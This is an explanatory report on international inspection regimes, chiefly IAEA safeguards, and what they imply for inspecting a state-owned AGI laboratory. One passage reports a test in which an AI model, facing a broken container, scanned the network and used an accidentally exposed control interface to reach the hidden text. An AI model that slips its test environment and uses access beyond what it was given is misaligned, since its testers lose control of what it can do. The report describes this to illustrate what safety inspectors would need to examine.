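# International inspection of state strategic facilities and of a state-owned AGI laboratory

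## Inspection, consent and the case of a state-owned AGI laboratory

International inspection means sending officials of an international body, or of another state, into a country to check whether its government is keeping an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that nuclear material stays in declared, peaceful use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical factories and weapon depots. From 1988, American and Soviet inspectors were stationed at the gates of each other's missile factories. A standing body whose staff make such visits is an inspectorate, and the country they visit is the inspected state.

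Several writers have proposed an inspectorate for artificial intelligence. A state-owned AGI laboratory would be the hardest place for it to inspect. Such a laboratory is a government-owned organisation that builds artificial general intelligence, which is AI meant to match or exceed people at most intellectual work. No inspectorate has ever entered one, so any estimate of what foreign safety inspectors could achieve there must be based on comparisons with plants, depots and factories that governments also guarded closely but opened to inspectors under certain conditions.

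### Why inspectors need consent

A government has no general duty to admit foreign officials. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated in its 1927 *Lotus* judgment that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of law permits it. The rule that permits inspection is nearly always a treaty, and under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligation for a state outside it without that state's consent. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the IAEA has no right under it to look for weapons work there.

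A state consents only to the inspection terms in the treaty and its annexes, which set out which buildings inspectors may enter, how much notice they must give and which instruments they may carry. It can also withdraw that consent. A member may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, or the Chemical Weapons Convention on ninety days' notice, if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

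Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter provides one narrow exception to the need for consent. It allows the Security Council to declare a threat to international peace and then order sanctions or authorise force, and every UN member has agreed in advance to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council used this power to impose inspections on Iraq in 1991. A Chapter VII decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The two countries most likely to build a state-owned AGI laboratory are both permanent members and could veto such a decision, so the exception is almost useless against them.

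### Seeing, verifying and compelling

People who call for "strong inspections" often conflate the powers to see, to verify and to compel. Seeing means entering a site, taking measurements, interviewing staff and reading records. Verifying means reaching a justified conclusion from what one has seen. Compelling means obtaining access, or a change of conduct, against the state's will.

An inspector who walks through a hall of uranium-enrichment centrifuges sees only that the machines are running. To verify that they make only reactor fuel, the inspectorate also needs samples, instrument readings, and operating records that agree with both. If the samples contain bomb-grade uranium, the inspectorate cannot shut down the centrifuges itself. It reports the finding to its member states, which decide what to do.

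A state can verify some things without entering a site, using its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. For example, it can count missile silos from orbit. But even generous access can leave inspectors unable to conclude anything if what they are looking for leaves no trace in the rooms they visit. This matters a good deal for AI, where the suspicious activity may be a calculation.

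### Two kinds of inspection

Arms-control inspectors check whether a banned activity is occurring, while safety inspectors check whether a permitted activity is done safely. The two tasks require different amounts of knowledge.

Inspectors verifying a ban have a yes-or-no question to answer, and a state can often let them answer it while hiding nearly everything else. Safety is a matter of degree, and judging it requires a standard, an understanding of how the plant works and fails, and staff who will talk about their mistakes. A safety inspector therefore needs more information than an arms-control inspector, and it is the kind of information a secretive owner protects.

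*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a Gladstone AI study of how Washington might run such a project, describes an incident that illustrates the difference between arms-control and safety inspection. Testers asked o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, to recover hidden text from a software container, a sealed-off environment for running programs. The container failed to start. The model scanned the network to find out why, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new container that printed the text. An arms-control inspector would have nothing to report, because nothing in the incident broke a ban, but a safety inspector would want the logs, the network settings, the results of similar tests, and an account of what the staff changed afterwards.

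Arms-control treaties give inspectors a right of entry, but the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety does not. Under the convention, governments report on their own civil power reactors and question one another about them at review meetings. The IAEA's operational safety teams visit a plant only when its government invites them. Giving international safety inspectors a right to enter an AGI laboratory would therefore go further than what states have accepted for civil nuclear power plants.

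Some safety rules can be rewritten as bans, such as "no training run above a declared size" or "no model of this class outside an isolated network", which inspectors can check with arms-control methods. The quality of the laboratory's own safety tests is harder to express as a ban.

### What the laboratory contains

Compute means both the specialised chips that AI runs on and the calculations done on them. In training, the chips process very large amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, to improve its outputs. In inference, the chips run a finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer a question or carry out a task. The same chips can do both, so a visitor to the machine hall cannot tell by looking which is under way.

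Compute is bulky, but model weights are easy to move. Harris and Harris estimate that 3 to 5 gigawatts, between one and two per cent of all US generating capacity, would power about two million of Nvidia's H100 chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Nuclear accountancy works because a store is a kilogram short when someone removes a kilogram of plutonium. The same method would not detect the theft of weights if the thief copied the file and left the original in place.

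### An owner with secrets

Harris and Harris interviewed more than a hundred specialists, including special forces veterans, intelligence officers and researchers at the leading AI companies. They argue for taking a national project seriously, most of their sources are anonymous, and the published version of their study has long redactions. The study is good evidence of what security officials would ask for, but not of what a government will build. Nearly every measure on the officials' list would make an inspectorate's work harder.

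The Harrises want the project to meet "Security Level 5", a standard from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, for systems that the world's most capable cyber agencies would attack as a top priority. The standard calls for a completely isolated network, routine device inspections, and hardware with most of its communication functions disabled. The Harrises also want sites far from cities, partly because municipal records and freedom-of-information requests leak information. The project would check staff members' relatives and travel, continuously monitor their communications, and review their personal phones. These rules are meant to keep out people much like foreign inspectors.

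Ordinary inspection tools could also leak a laboratory's secrets. Researchers told the Harrises that some single insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could pass such an insight to another in a ten-minute conversation. An inspector's interview with a scientist could easily last longer. The Harrises also watched hackers reconstruct the architecture of a small AI model using only the power consumption of the hardware running it. An inspectorate might want to measure the racks' power use, but that demonstration would give a security officer reason to refuse.

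Everyone the Harrises spoke to agreed that the project's energy footprint would be too large to conceal from adversaries. The intelligence specialists they consulted thought that splitting the chips among several sites would not help, because the links between the sites would be too exposed. Other governments would probably know that the laboratory existed and roughly how big it was, but they would not know what it was computing.

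When a private company builds AI, a government can pass a law, send its own inspectors, and admit foreign ones over the company's objections. At a state-owned laboratory, the same government runs the project, writes its safety rules, classifies its records and decides whether to honour the treaty. The Harrises propose serious safeguards, including a full-time official for AI control and protection for whistleblowers, but that official would report to the project's own leadership. They also heard repeatedly that some AI companies use their policy teams to filter what the government learns, and urged officials to speak to the researchers directly. A government that owned the laboratory could filter what foreigners learn in the same way. Khanna (2026) argues in *Who should own AI?*, on more general grounds, that the state does better as referee than as main player.

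As for inspection by rivals, no national security professional the Harrises spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. The Harrises see one possible exception in tamper-proof monitoring built into the chips, which would not require trust, but in April 2025 they judged it to be years away. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that RAND has since advised the US government to build technology for verifying potential agreements.

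### How far governments have gone

The US government has taken steps towards such a laboratory but has not created one. The Harrises concluded that the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, would probably have to oversee a superintelligence project in partnership with private companies, since most of their interviewees doubted that officials could manage the daily work. The department now leads the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025 with the aim of doubling scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department's *Artificial Intelligence* page (2024, since updated) describes the mission as a single system joining the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI.

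The programme consists mostly of research grants, although it uses the name "Super Intelligence" widely. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists twelve awards worth $159 million, part of a first-year total of 297 projects, for work such as a simulated copy of a fusion device and software to run particle accelerators. Much of the AI comes from outside the department, and *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. The department also plans its own models. *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (DeepTech深科技, 2026), a Chinese report on the plan, describes them as scientific models with openly published weights, which an inspectorate could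 download.

Where some of this work is done would matter more to inspectors than how ambitious it is. Los Alamos and Sandia, two nuclear weapons laboratories, lead thirteen Genesis projects, according to Horwath (2026), *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*. Los Alamos also runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS warns that an intrusion aimed at commercial AI secrets at such a laboratory could also yield intelligence on nuclear work. A government could reasonably object to inspectors on the same grounds.

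Outright ownership is still debated. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues for it. President Trump has considered public stakes in AI companies and Senator Bernie Sanders wants 50 per cent, though no legal mechanism exists, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive has reportedly suggested five per cent, which would not give the government control of a laboratory (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). In autumn 2026 Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence and gave it 120 days to recommend what the federal role in AI should be, according to *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026).

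A state can control an AI laboratory it does not own. The Harrises cite reports that DeepSeek, a private Chinese AI company, made some employees hand in their passports because their knowledge might include state secrets, and that would-be investors had to go through a provincial Communist Party committee first. An inspectorate seeking access to DeepSeek would be dealing with the Chinese state, regardless of who owns the company.

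### The evidence available

Nobody has inspected a state-owned AGI laboratory, so the evidence is indirect, and some of it is much stronger than the rest. Treaty texts establish what inspectors may demand, but inspectors may never exercise those rights. Inspection records show what governments actually allowed, but only at sites where they had already decided to allow some access. Trial inspections and instruments designed to protect secrets can show that a method works between willing partners. The only evidence of what happens when a partner stops being willing comes from cases of refusal, chiefly Iraq, North Korea and Iran, none of which had a veto in the Security Council. Laboratory measurements on AI hardware bear directly on what an instrument could detect in a machine hall, although a signal that is clear on a cooperative operator's chips may disappear when the operator wants to hide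 it. Published designs for AI inspection show how the parts might fit together, but they are arguments about feasibility and only as reliable as the measurements and precedents they rest on.

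## What IAEA inspectors may see in states without nuclear weapons

The IAEA runs the most developed inspection system that governments have accepted, and its inspectors have the widest rights in countries that have promised never to build nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires these countries to accept safeguards, which are the IAEA's accounting, inspection and surveillance of nuclear material. A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all the nuclear material a country has in peaceful use. The model for such agreements is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), an IAEA document known as INFCIRC/153.

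The model agreement's only purpose is to detect in time, and so deter, the diversion of nuclear material to weapons or unknown uses. Assessing reactor safety is not part of a safeguards inspector's job.

### The state's accounts

The state makes the first count of its nuclear material. It divides its nuclear industry into "material balance areas", zones where operators can measure everything that enters and leaves. Before material enters a new plant, the state gives the IAEA design information covering the plant's layout and capacity, how material will move through it, and how operators will measure that material. Inspectors may visit to check that the plant matches this information. The first design information used to be due 180 days before material arrived, but in 1992 the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors made it due as soon as the government decides to build.

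Operators then record every receipt, shipment and loss and keep the records for at least five years. The state reports changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. From time to time the operator takes stock, and the accountants work out a figure called material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant opens the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and ships 100. The books show 520 kilograms. If the stocktake finds 517, three kilograms are unaccounted for. The plutonium may be stuck in pipes, somebody may have taken it, or the difference may be a measurement error. Inspectors check the count by comparing the state's reports with the plant's records, measuring some of the material with their own instruments and taking duplicate samples for analysis.

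Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows the next inspector whether someone has opened a container, though it does not prevent them from doing so. The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* lists the deceptions these devices are meant to detect, such as replacing fuel assemblies with dummies or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. The work is mostly routine. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

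A state's audit of a plant is a weaker check when the state also owns the plant. The model agreement allows for this by making the operators' independence from the state's accounting system one criterion for how much the IAEA inspects. By that criterion, foreign inspectors should do more of the checking themselves at a state-owned AGI laboratory.

### How much missing material matters

No plant can account for every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA uses a threshold called the "significant quantity". Its glossary defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure allows for losses in manufacture. How quickly the IAEA needs to notice missing material depends on how long a state would need to turn it into metal parts for a bomb, assuming its factories are ready and tested.

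| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium compounds, such as oxides | as above | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

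A state might divert enough material for a weapon without reaching the IAEA's threshold, the "significant quantity". Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that this threshold is often wrongly described as the minimum needed for a bomb, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium instead of 8. Moore estimates that the IAEA, which is already short of money, would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted the American figure. The threshold used to define a successful inspection system is therefore partly a budget decision.

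Theft is harder to rule out at large plants. If a plant processed 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within one per cent, its accounts could be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if nothing had been stolen. The IAEA adds seals and cameras at such plants because accounting alone cannot rule out theft.

An AI agreement would also need a threshold, probably an amount of computing used in training. This threshold would go out of date much faster than a nuclear one. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, but a better training method can lower the computing needed for a given model, perhaps tenfold if the researchers who spoke to the Harrises are right. An inspectorate would therefore have to revise its threshold repeatedly, but under INFCIRC/153 even an addition to the list of covered source materials, which includes natural uranium,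 binds a state only if the state accepts it.

### Where inspectors may go

During routine inspections, inspectors have access only to the "strategic points" that the IAEA and the state have agreed on, and to the accounting and operating records. A strategic point is a place where, in normal conditions, inspectors can take a key measurement or install a seal or camera. Together, the points are supposed to provide all the information needed for safeguards and no more. Until the two sides agree on these points, inspectors may visit any location where the state's first report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that there is nuclear material.

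The IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine visit to a plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above five per cent, and a week's notice for most other plants. It may make some routine visits, chosen at random, without notice, but where practicable it must tell the state the general periods in which to expect them.

The agreement also limits inspection time. A reactor gets at most 50 inspector-days a year. For a plant handling plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the limit is 30 × √*E* inspector-days a year or 450, whichever is greater. *E* is roughly the kilograms of plutonium the plant holds or processes in a year, with uranium counted at a fraction of its weight that depends on its enrichment. A plant with 900 kilograms of plutonium could therefore receive up to 900 inspector-days a year, and one with four times as much plutonium could receive only twice as many.

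Other clauses protect the plant's secrets:

- The IAEA may require only the minimum information it needs, and must keep what it learns confidential.
- Inspectors can study especially sensitive drawings on the state's premises, without taking copies to Vienna.
- The state may ask for a separate accounting zone around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors measure what goes in and what comes out.
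- State officials may accompany the inspectors, provided they do not delay or obstruct them.
- Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to staff. They must ask the operator to do it.

An AI laboratory could probably accept most of these terms. Inspectors might read a network diagram in a locked room, for example, or check the power entering a hall without seeing the programs running inside. But a separate accounting zone would not work for model weights, because they can be copied.

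The state can also reject individual inspectors. The Director General, who heads the IAEA, proposes each inspector by name and nationality, and the state has 30 days to answer. It may also object later to someone it has already accepted. The agreement does not require it to give a reason. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. This veto would do more damage at an AGI laboratory than at a reactor, because few people can judge the safety of an advanced AI system, and many of those who can have worked for a competitor or a rival government. A state could reject qualified inspectors one at a time, each on plausible security grounds, until none were left.

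### The submarine exemption

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids non-nuclear-weapon states from building nuclear explosives but allows them to power submarines with reactors. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for such a military use. The state must promise not to use the material in explosives while it is outside safeguards, and must show that the military use does not break any separate promise to use the material only peacefully. The state and the IAEA then agree on how long safeguards will not apply and what the state will report. The state must tell the IAEA the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA has no right to approve the military activity or to learn classified details of it.

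No state had used the paragraph before Australia began talks under it. Under AUKUS, a 2021 pact, the United States and Britain are helping Australia acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines. American and British naval reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, and one reactor core contains many significant quantities. According to a statement by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, the three countries' agreement on naval propulsion allows the material to reach Australia only once an arrangement is in place under Article 14, which is the same provision in Australia's own agreement with the IAEA.

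That arrangement was still unfinished in June 2026, the mission told the Board in *Agenda item 11* (2026). The two sides were discussing how to draw the accounting zone and how to inspect the new facilities. IAEA inspectors had already visited relevant places in Australia and taken environmental samples. The partners promise that the IAEA will be able to confirm, throughout the submarines' lives, that nobody has diverted the fuel. That would be much more than paragraph 14 requires, but it remains a promise by the governments that want the submarines until the arrangement's text exists.

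When the talks end, the Director General will send the arrangement to the Board for "appropriate action", but governments disagree about what that phrase means. In November 2026, responding to a similar South Korean plan, China argued that the Board and all member states should decide how the IAEA monitors submarine fuel. The United States replied that the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026). The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reports that South Korea had formally asked for talks two months earlier and hopes to launch its first submarine in the mid-2030s. Brazil is negotiating under an equivalent article of its own agreement, according to InDepthNews.

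A similar clause in an AI treaty could exempt nearly everything that matters, because a government could classify its most capable models as military, promise not to use them for whatever the treaty bans, and withdraw the work from inspection. The IAEA knows how many kilograms of uranium have left inspection and can measure what comes back, but if a laboratory returned a model's weights to civilian use, inspectors could not tell whether the military had kept a copy.

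### Special inspections

Under the model agreement, the IAEA may seek a special inspection if it considers the information it has, including the state's explanations, inadequate for its task. A special inspection can involve extra visits, access to additional information or to places beyond the strategic points, or both. The agreement does not limit these inspections to sites the state has declared.

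The IAEA's right to special inspections is limited. The IAEA must first consult the state, and it obtains the additional access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the state can put its case to the Board, and either side can ask for arbitration. If the Board decides that access is essential and urgent, it can call on the state to grant it without waiting for arbitration. But the state can still refuse, as North Korea did in 1993. The IAEA had carried out only one special inspection before then, in Romania in 1992, at the Romanian government's request.

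Requesting a special inspection is awkward because it amounts to publicly accusing the state. If inspectors can go beyond the places they routinely visit only by making such an accusation, they will probably seldom do so.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement and passed its routine inspections while running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the inspectors visited. The programme's discovery after the 1991 Gulf War showed that careful accounts of declared material reveal little about undeclared material. In 1997 the Board approved the model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), a supplement that widens what states declare and where inspectors may go.

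A state with an Additional Protocol must describe every building on a nuclear site, its uranium mines and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. It must also declare the manufacture and export of listed equipment, such as parts for enrichment centrifuges. Manufacturing declarations are annual, export declarations are quarterly, and the IAEA may visit the manufacturing locations (Goodman and Stern, 2023, *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*). These reports let analysts look for mismatches, such as a factory making centrifuge parts in a country that has declared no enrichment plant. The AI equivalent would be a register of chip factories, chip shipments and data centres.

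The protocol also covers nuclear fuel cycle research that uses no nuclear material, with stricter rules for government work than for private work. A state must declare such research wherever it funds, authorises or controls it. For purely private research, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to declare it, and only in a few sensitive fields. Under similar rules, a state would have a stronger duty to declare an AGI laboratory's work if it owned the laboratory. But the declaration requires only a general description and a location, and the protocol exempts theoretical and basic research, which is how a new training method might well begin.

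Visits under the protocol, called "complementary access", usually require 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already on a nuclear site can ask to enter any other building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Such short notice leaves little time to dismantle a machine. It would achieve much less in a computer hall, where staff could easily stop a program or delete a file before inspectors entered, unless tamper-resistant logs were already recording activity.

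Inspectors may also take environmental samples by wiping walls and equipment with cotton cloths. Laboratories then measure the mix of isotopes in single particles of dust, which can show whether someone enriched uranium there years earlier. The IAEA reported to its Board that samples taken during complementary access in 2019 and 2020 contained man-made uranium particles from three places that Iran had never declared. An AI training run leaves no comparable residue for inspectors to sample.

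The protocol gives inspectors less than "anywhere, anytime" access. Away from nuclear sites, they usually visit a declared location to resolve a specific question, and the IAEA must normally let the state explain first. The IAEA can ask to take samples at any location it names. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the request by other means, such as sampling nearby.

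Article 7 sets the terms for managed access, meaning entry on conditions that protect secrets. A state may request managed access to prevent the spread of weapon-related knowledge, to meet safety or security rules, or to protect commercial secrets. The conditions must not stop inspectors from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. *Part 784—Complementary Access* (2008), the part of the US Code of Federal Regulations that covers such visits, allows officials to remove sensitive papers from offices and cover displays and equipment. The United States has nuclear weapons, and its protocol includes a national security exclusion that the model text does not offer other states. The Chemical Weapons Convention also provides for managed access.

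An inspector can check for enriched uranium by sampling the dust around a covered machine, but a safety inspector at an AI laboratory may need to examine the very technology the laboratory wants to keep secret.

States are free to decline the protocol. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in June 2025, and 47 of them had no protocol in force. A planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia omits the protocol, but the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, still called the inspection terms "very satisfactory", according to nuclear-news' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal ‘very satisfactory’* (2026). If a state declines, the IAEA will not consider concluding that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, because it considers that conclusion only for states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol.

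### From a finding to the Security Council

The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, sets out what happens when inspectors find a violation:

1. The inspectors report it to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board.
3. If the Board agrees that the state has broken its agreement, it calls on the state to put things right.
4. The Board reports the violation to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.
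5. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off IAEA assistance, demand the return of materials supplied through the IAEA, and suspend the state's membership rights.

Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the Board may go to the Security Council if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that there was no diversion. It does not have to prove that the state diverted anything. The state must have every reasonable chance to reassure the Board, but it cannot take the finding to arbitration. Paragraph 19 is perhaps the most useful clause in the system for an AI treaty to copy, because a state gains less by withholding information from inspectors. The IAEA (2026) used similar language in January 2026, when it warned Iran that it could not rule out diversion without reports and access. *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (nuclear-news,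 2026) reports that Iran had still not given inspectors the access they wanted in October, when Grossi appealed to it at the Security Council.

The IAEA has no police, and its inspectors have no right to break a lock. Its own penalties mainly hurt countries that depend on its help, which the United States and China do not. Anything stronger has to come from individual governments or the Security Council, and the Council may do nothing. In June 2011 the Board found that Syria had broken its agreement by secretly building a reactor at Dair Alzour, which Israel had bombed in 2007. The Board reported the case to the Council, although Russia and China voted against doing so. The Council discussed it and took no action.

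## Voluntary offer agreements of the five nuclear-weapon states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and does not oblige any of them to admit IAEA inspectors. All five still admit a few under voluntary offer agreements, in which the state gives the IAEA a list of civilian nuclear facilities and the IAEA chooses some of them to inspect. This is the closest precedent for a powerful government opening an industry it also uses for defence to inspectors. The two countries most likely to build a state-owned AGI laboratory are both among the five.

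### An answer to a commercial complaint

In 1967, during negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that only countries without nuclear weapons would have to accept safeguards. According to the history published with the State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, they feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn their industrial secrets, while American and British competitors would face no inspections. By the end of the year, the dispute had become a serious obstacle to the treaty.

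On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson promised that the United States would let the IAEA apply safeguards to all its nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. The State Department credits the two offers with winning over key industrial countries. This is its account of its own diplomacy, but according to the preamble to the US agreement, the offer was indeed meant to show other countries that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. Nobody expected the inspections to reveal whether the United States was building nuclear weapons, since it was doing so openly.

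In 1970 and 1971, nearly fifty governments worked out the terms of safeguards agreements and realised that the United States and Britain had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined. Inspecting everything the two countries offered would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget. To limit the cost, Australia proposed that the IAEA carry out full inspections only at plants that had an advanced design or mattered in international competition, and the IAEA adopted those criteria. It therefore never planned to inspect most of the American facilities it was about to gain the right to inspect.

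### How the US agreement works

The United States signed its agreement in 1977, and it took effect in December 1980. Article 1 covers nuclear material in all US facilities except those "associated with activities with direct national security significance", a phrase the agreement does not define. The State Department says the United States has "sole authority" to decide which facilities qualify.

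The US eligible facilities list contains facilities that the government has reviewed and judged to have no direct national security significance. The first list had more than 200 entries, including commercial plants licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Department of Energy sites. When the Senate approved the agreement in 1980, it attached conditions that still require the executive branch to give Congress notifications and explanations. The State Department's *Delegation of the Authority To Submit to the Congress Certain Notifications* (2020) delegated this duty to an assistant secretary.

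The IAEA, not the United States, then chooses from the list. The only constraint on its choice is that it must help the government avoid treating similar American companies differently, because a fuel manufacturer with inspectors on site might complain that its competitor had none. From 1981 to 1988 the IAEA did this by rotation, picking a different commercial fuel plant and two power reactors about every two years. At the plants it chooses, it must follow the same procedures as at similar plants in countries without nuclear weapons.

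A separate protocol, signed with the agreement and unrelated to the later Additional Protocol, created a category of facilities with lighter requirements. These facilities submit design information and accounts, and inspectors may check the design on site but do not make routine inspections. Australia and others had wanted every eligible facility to meet at least some requirements like these. The IAEA feared that the paperwork would overwhelm its staff, so it received the right to choose the facilities in this category as well.

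The United States can withdraw either whole facilities or some of the nuclear material in them from safeguards. Under Article 34, it may remove any facility from the list at any time. If the IAEA is inspecting the facility, the government must give advance notice, stating the date and how much nuclear material is inside, unless there are "exceptional circumstances". Under Article 12, it may leave the facility on the list and withdraw some of the material, again after telling the IAEA. It does not have to give a reason, and the agreement does not limit what it does with the material afterwards.

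In effect, IAEA inspectors in the United States check whether the government notifies them before it removes material. If they were monitoring a store of 500 kilograms of plutonium, the United States could notify the IAEA, move 100 kilograms to a weapons plant and remain in compliance. If the inspectors found 100 kilograms missing without notice, that would be a violation. The IAEA's Board could refer it to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

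That is a far weaker commitment than the submarine exemption places on a country such as Australia.

### The national security exclusion in the Additional Protocol

All five states also have additional protocols. The United States signed its protocol in 1998, and it entered into force in January 2009. It contains all the measures in the model text, but Article 1 adds a national security exclusion that lets the United States refuse to apply the protocol where doing so would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance, or to locations or information associated with them. The United States may also use managed access around such activities.

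This exclusion is broader than the one in the 1977 agreement. The older clause applies to whole facilities, and the government uses it in advance by leaving a site off the list. The newer one also protects information, so officials can use it to withhold a single document or close a single room at a site they have already declared. At an AGI laboratory, "information associated with" a military activity could include training logs, test results and anything a researcher says in an interview. Officials could therefore admit inspectors to the building and still withhold nearly everything needed to judge whether the work was safe.

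Congress added its own restrictions in the United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act of 2006, codified at 22 U.S.C. 8101 and following. The Act bars the government from declaring any Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance, or opening it to inspection under the protocol. Government staff must accompany IAEA inspectors at all times, and nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism may not serve as inspectors. If a private owner refuses entry, officials need a warrant. The President must report to Congress before the IAEA uses environmental sampling at an American location.

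An AI treaty would probably need a similar statute to take effect inside the United States, and Congress could narrow the inspectors' access when writing it, as it also did for chemical inspections. The inspectorate could therefore expect no more access than the negotiated text provides.

In practice, the IAEA has received more paperwork than access from the United States under the protocol. In 2018 the United States submitted 27 declarations and received no visits under the protocol, according to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019). The only two such visits in the five states that year were in France. The IAEA (2020) reported no such visits in any of the five states in 2019.

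The IAEA also seeks information through the five states' declarations that could strengthen its conclusions about countries without nuclear weapons. Similarly, an American or Chinese declaration of chip exports could help an inspectorate find an unreported data centre in a third country, even if it revealed nothing about the exporter's own laboratory.

### Differences among the five

The *Voluntary Offer Agreement* page of Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, describes the agreements as covering "some or all" of each state's peaceful nuclear activities. The United States and Britain offer their whole civil sector with exclusions, while China, France and Russia offer only what they designate. The last column of the table comes from Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website that draws on the IAEA's annual report for 2019. The website's entry for 2020 lists the same kinds of facility.

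| State | Scope of the offer | Right of withdrawal | Facilities under safeguards, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Peaceful facilities that China designates | May withdraw material or facilities after notifying the IAEA | Power reactor, research reactor, enrichment plant |
| France | Civil material in facilities, or parts of them, that France designates | May withdraw material or facilities after notifying the IAEA | Fuel fabrication plant, reprocessing plant, enrichment plant |
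| Russia | Peaceful facilities that Russia designates | May withdraw material or facilities after notifying the IAEA | One storage facility |
| United Kingdom | Material and facilities in the civil fuel cycle | May remove facilities or withdraw material for national security reasons | Enrichment plant, two storage facilities |
| United States | All facilities except those of direct national security significance | May remove any facility at any time, in exceptional circumstances without advance notice | One storage facility |

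Britain has had two agreements. The first, from the 1970s, was with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear community. Euratom's own inspectors, employed by the European Commission, checked civil nuclear material throughout Britain, even at plants that Britain had not listed for IAEA inspection or that the IAEA had not chosen. The Euratom treaty exempts material for defence. France still accepts the same arrangement.

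Britain left Euratom when it left the European Union. It signed a new safeguards agreement and additional protocol with the IAEA in 2018, and the IAEA reported that both entered into force in 2020, so that safeguards continued without a break. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) took over the domestic work from the European Commission. It sends the IAEA accounting reports and basic design information for every facility on offer, including those the IAEA has not selected. The IAEA's role changed little, but Britain lost the only foreign inspectors with a duty to cover its whole civil nuclear industry. Britain and France had both accepted that wider scrutiny from a community of close allies, which suggests that an AI inspectorate formed by allies might obtain broader access than a global one, although it would not cover the rival laboratory that most worried its members.

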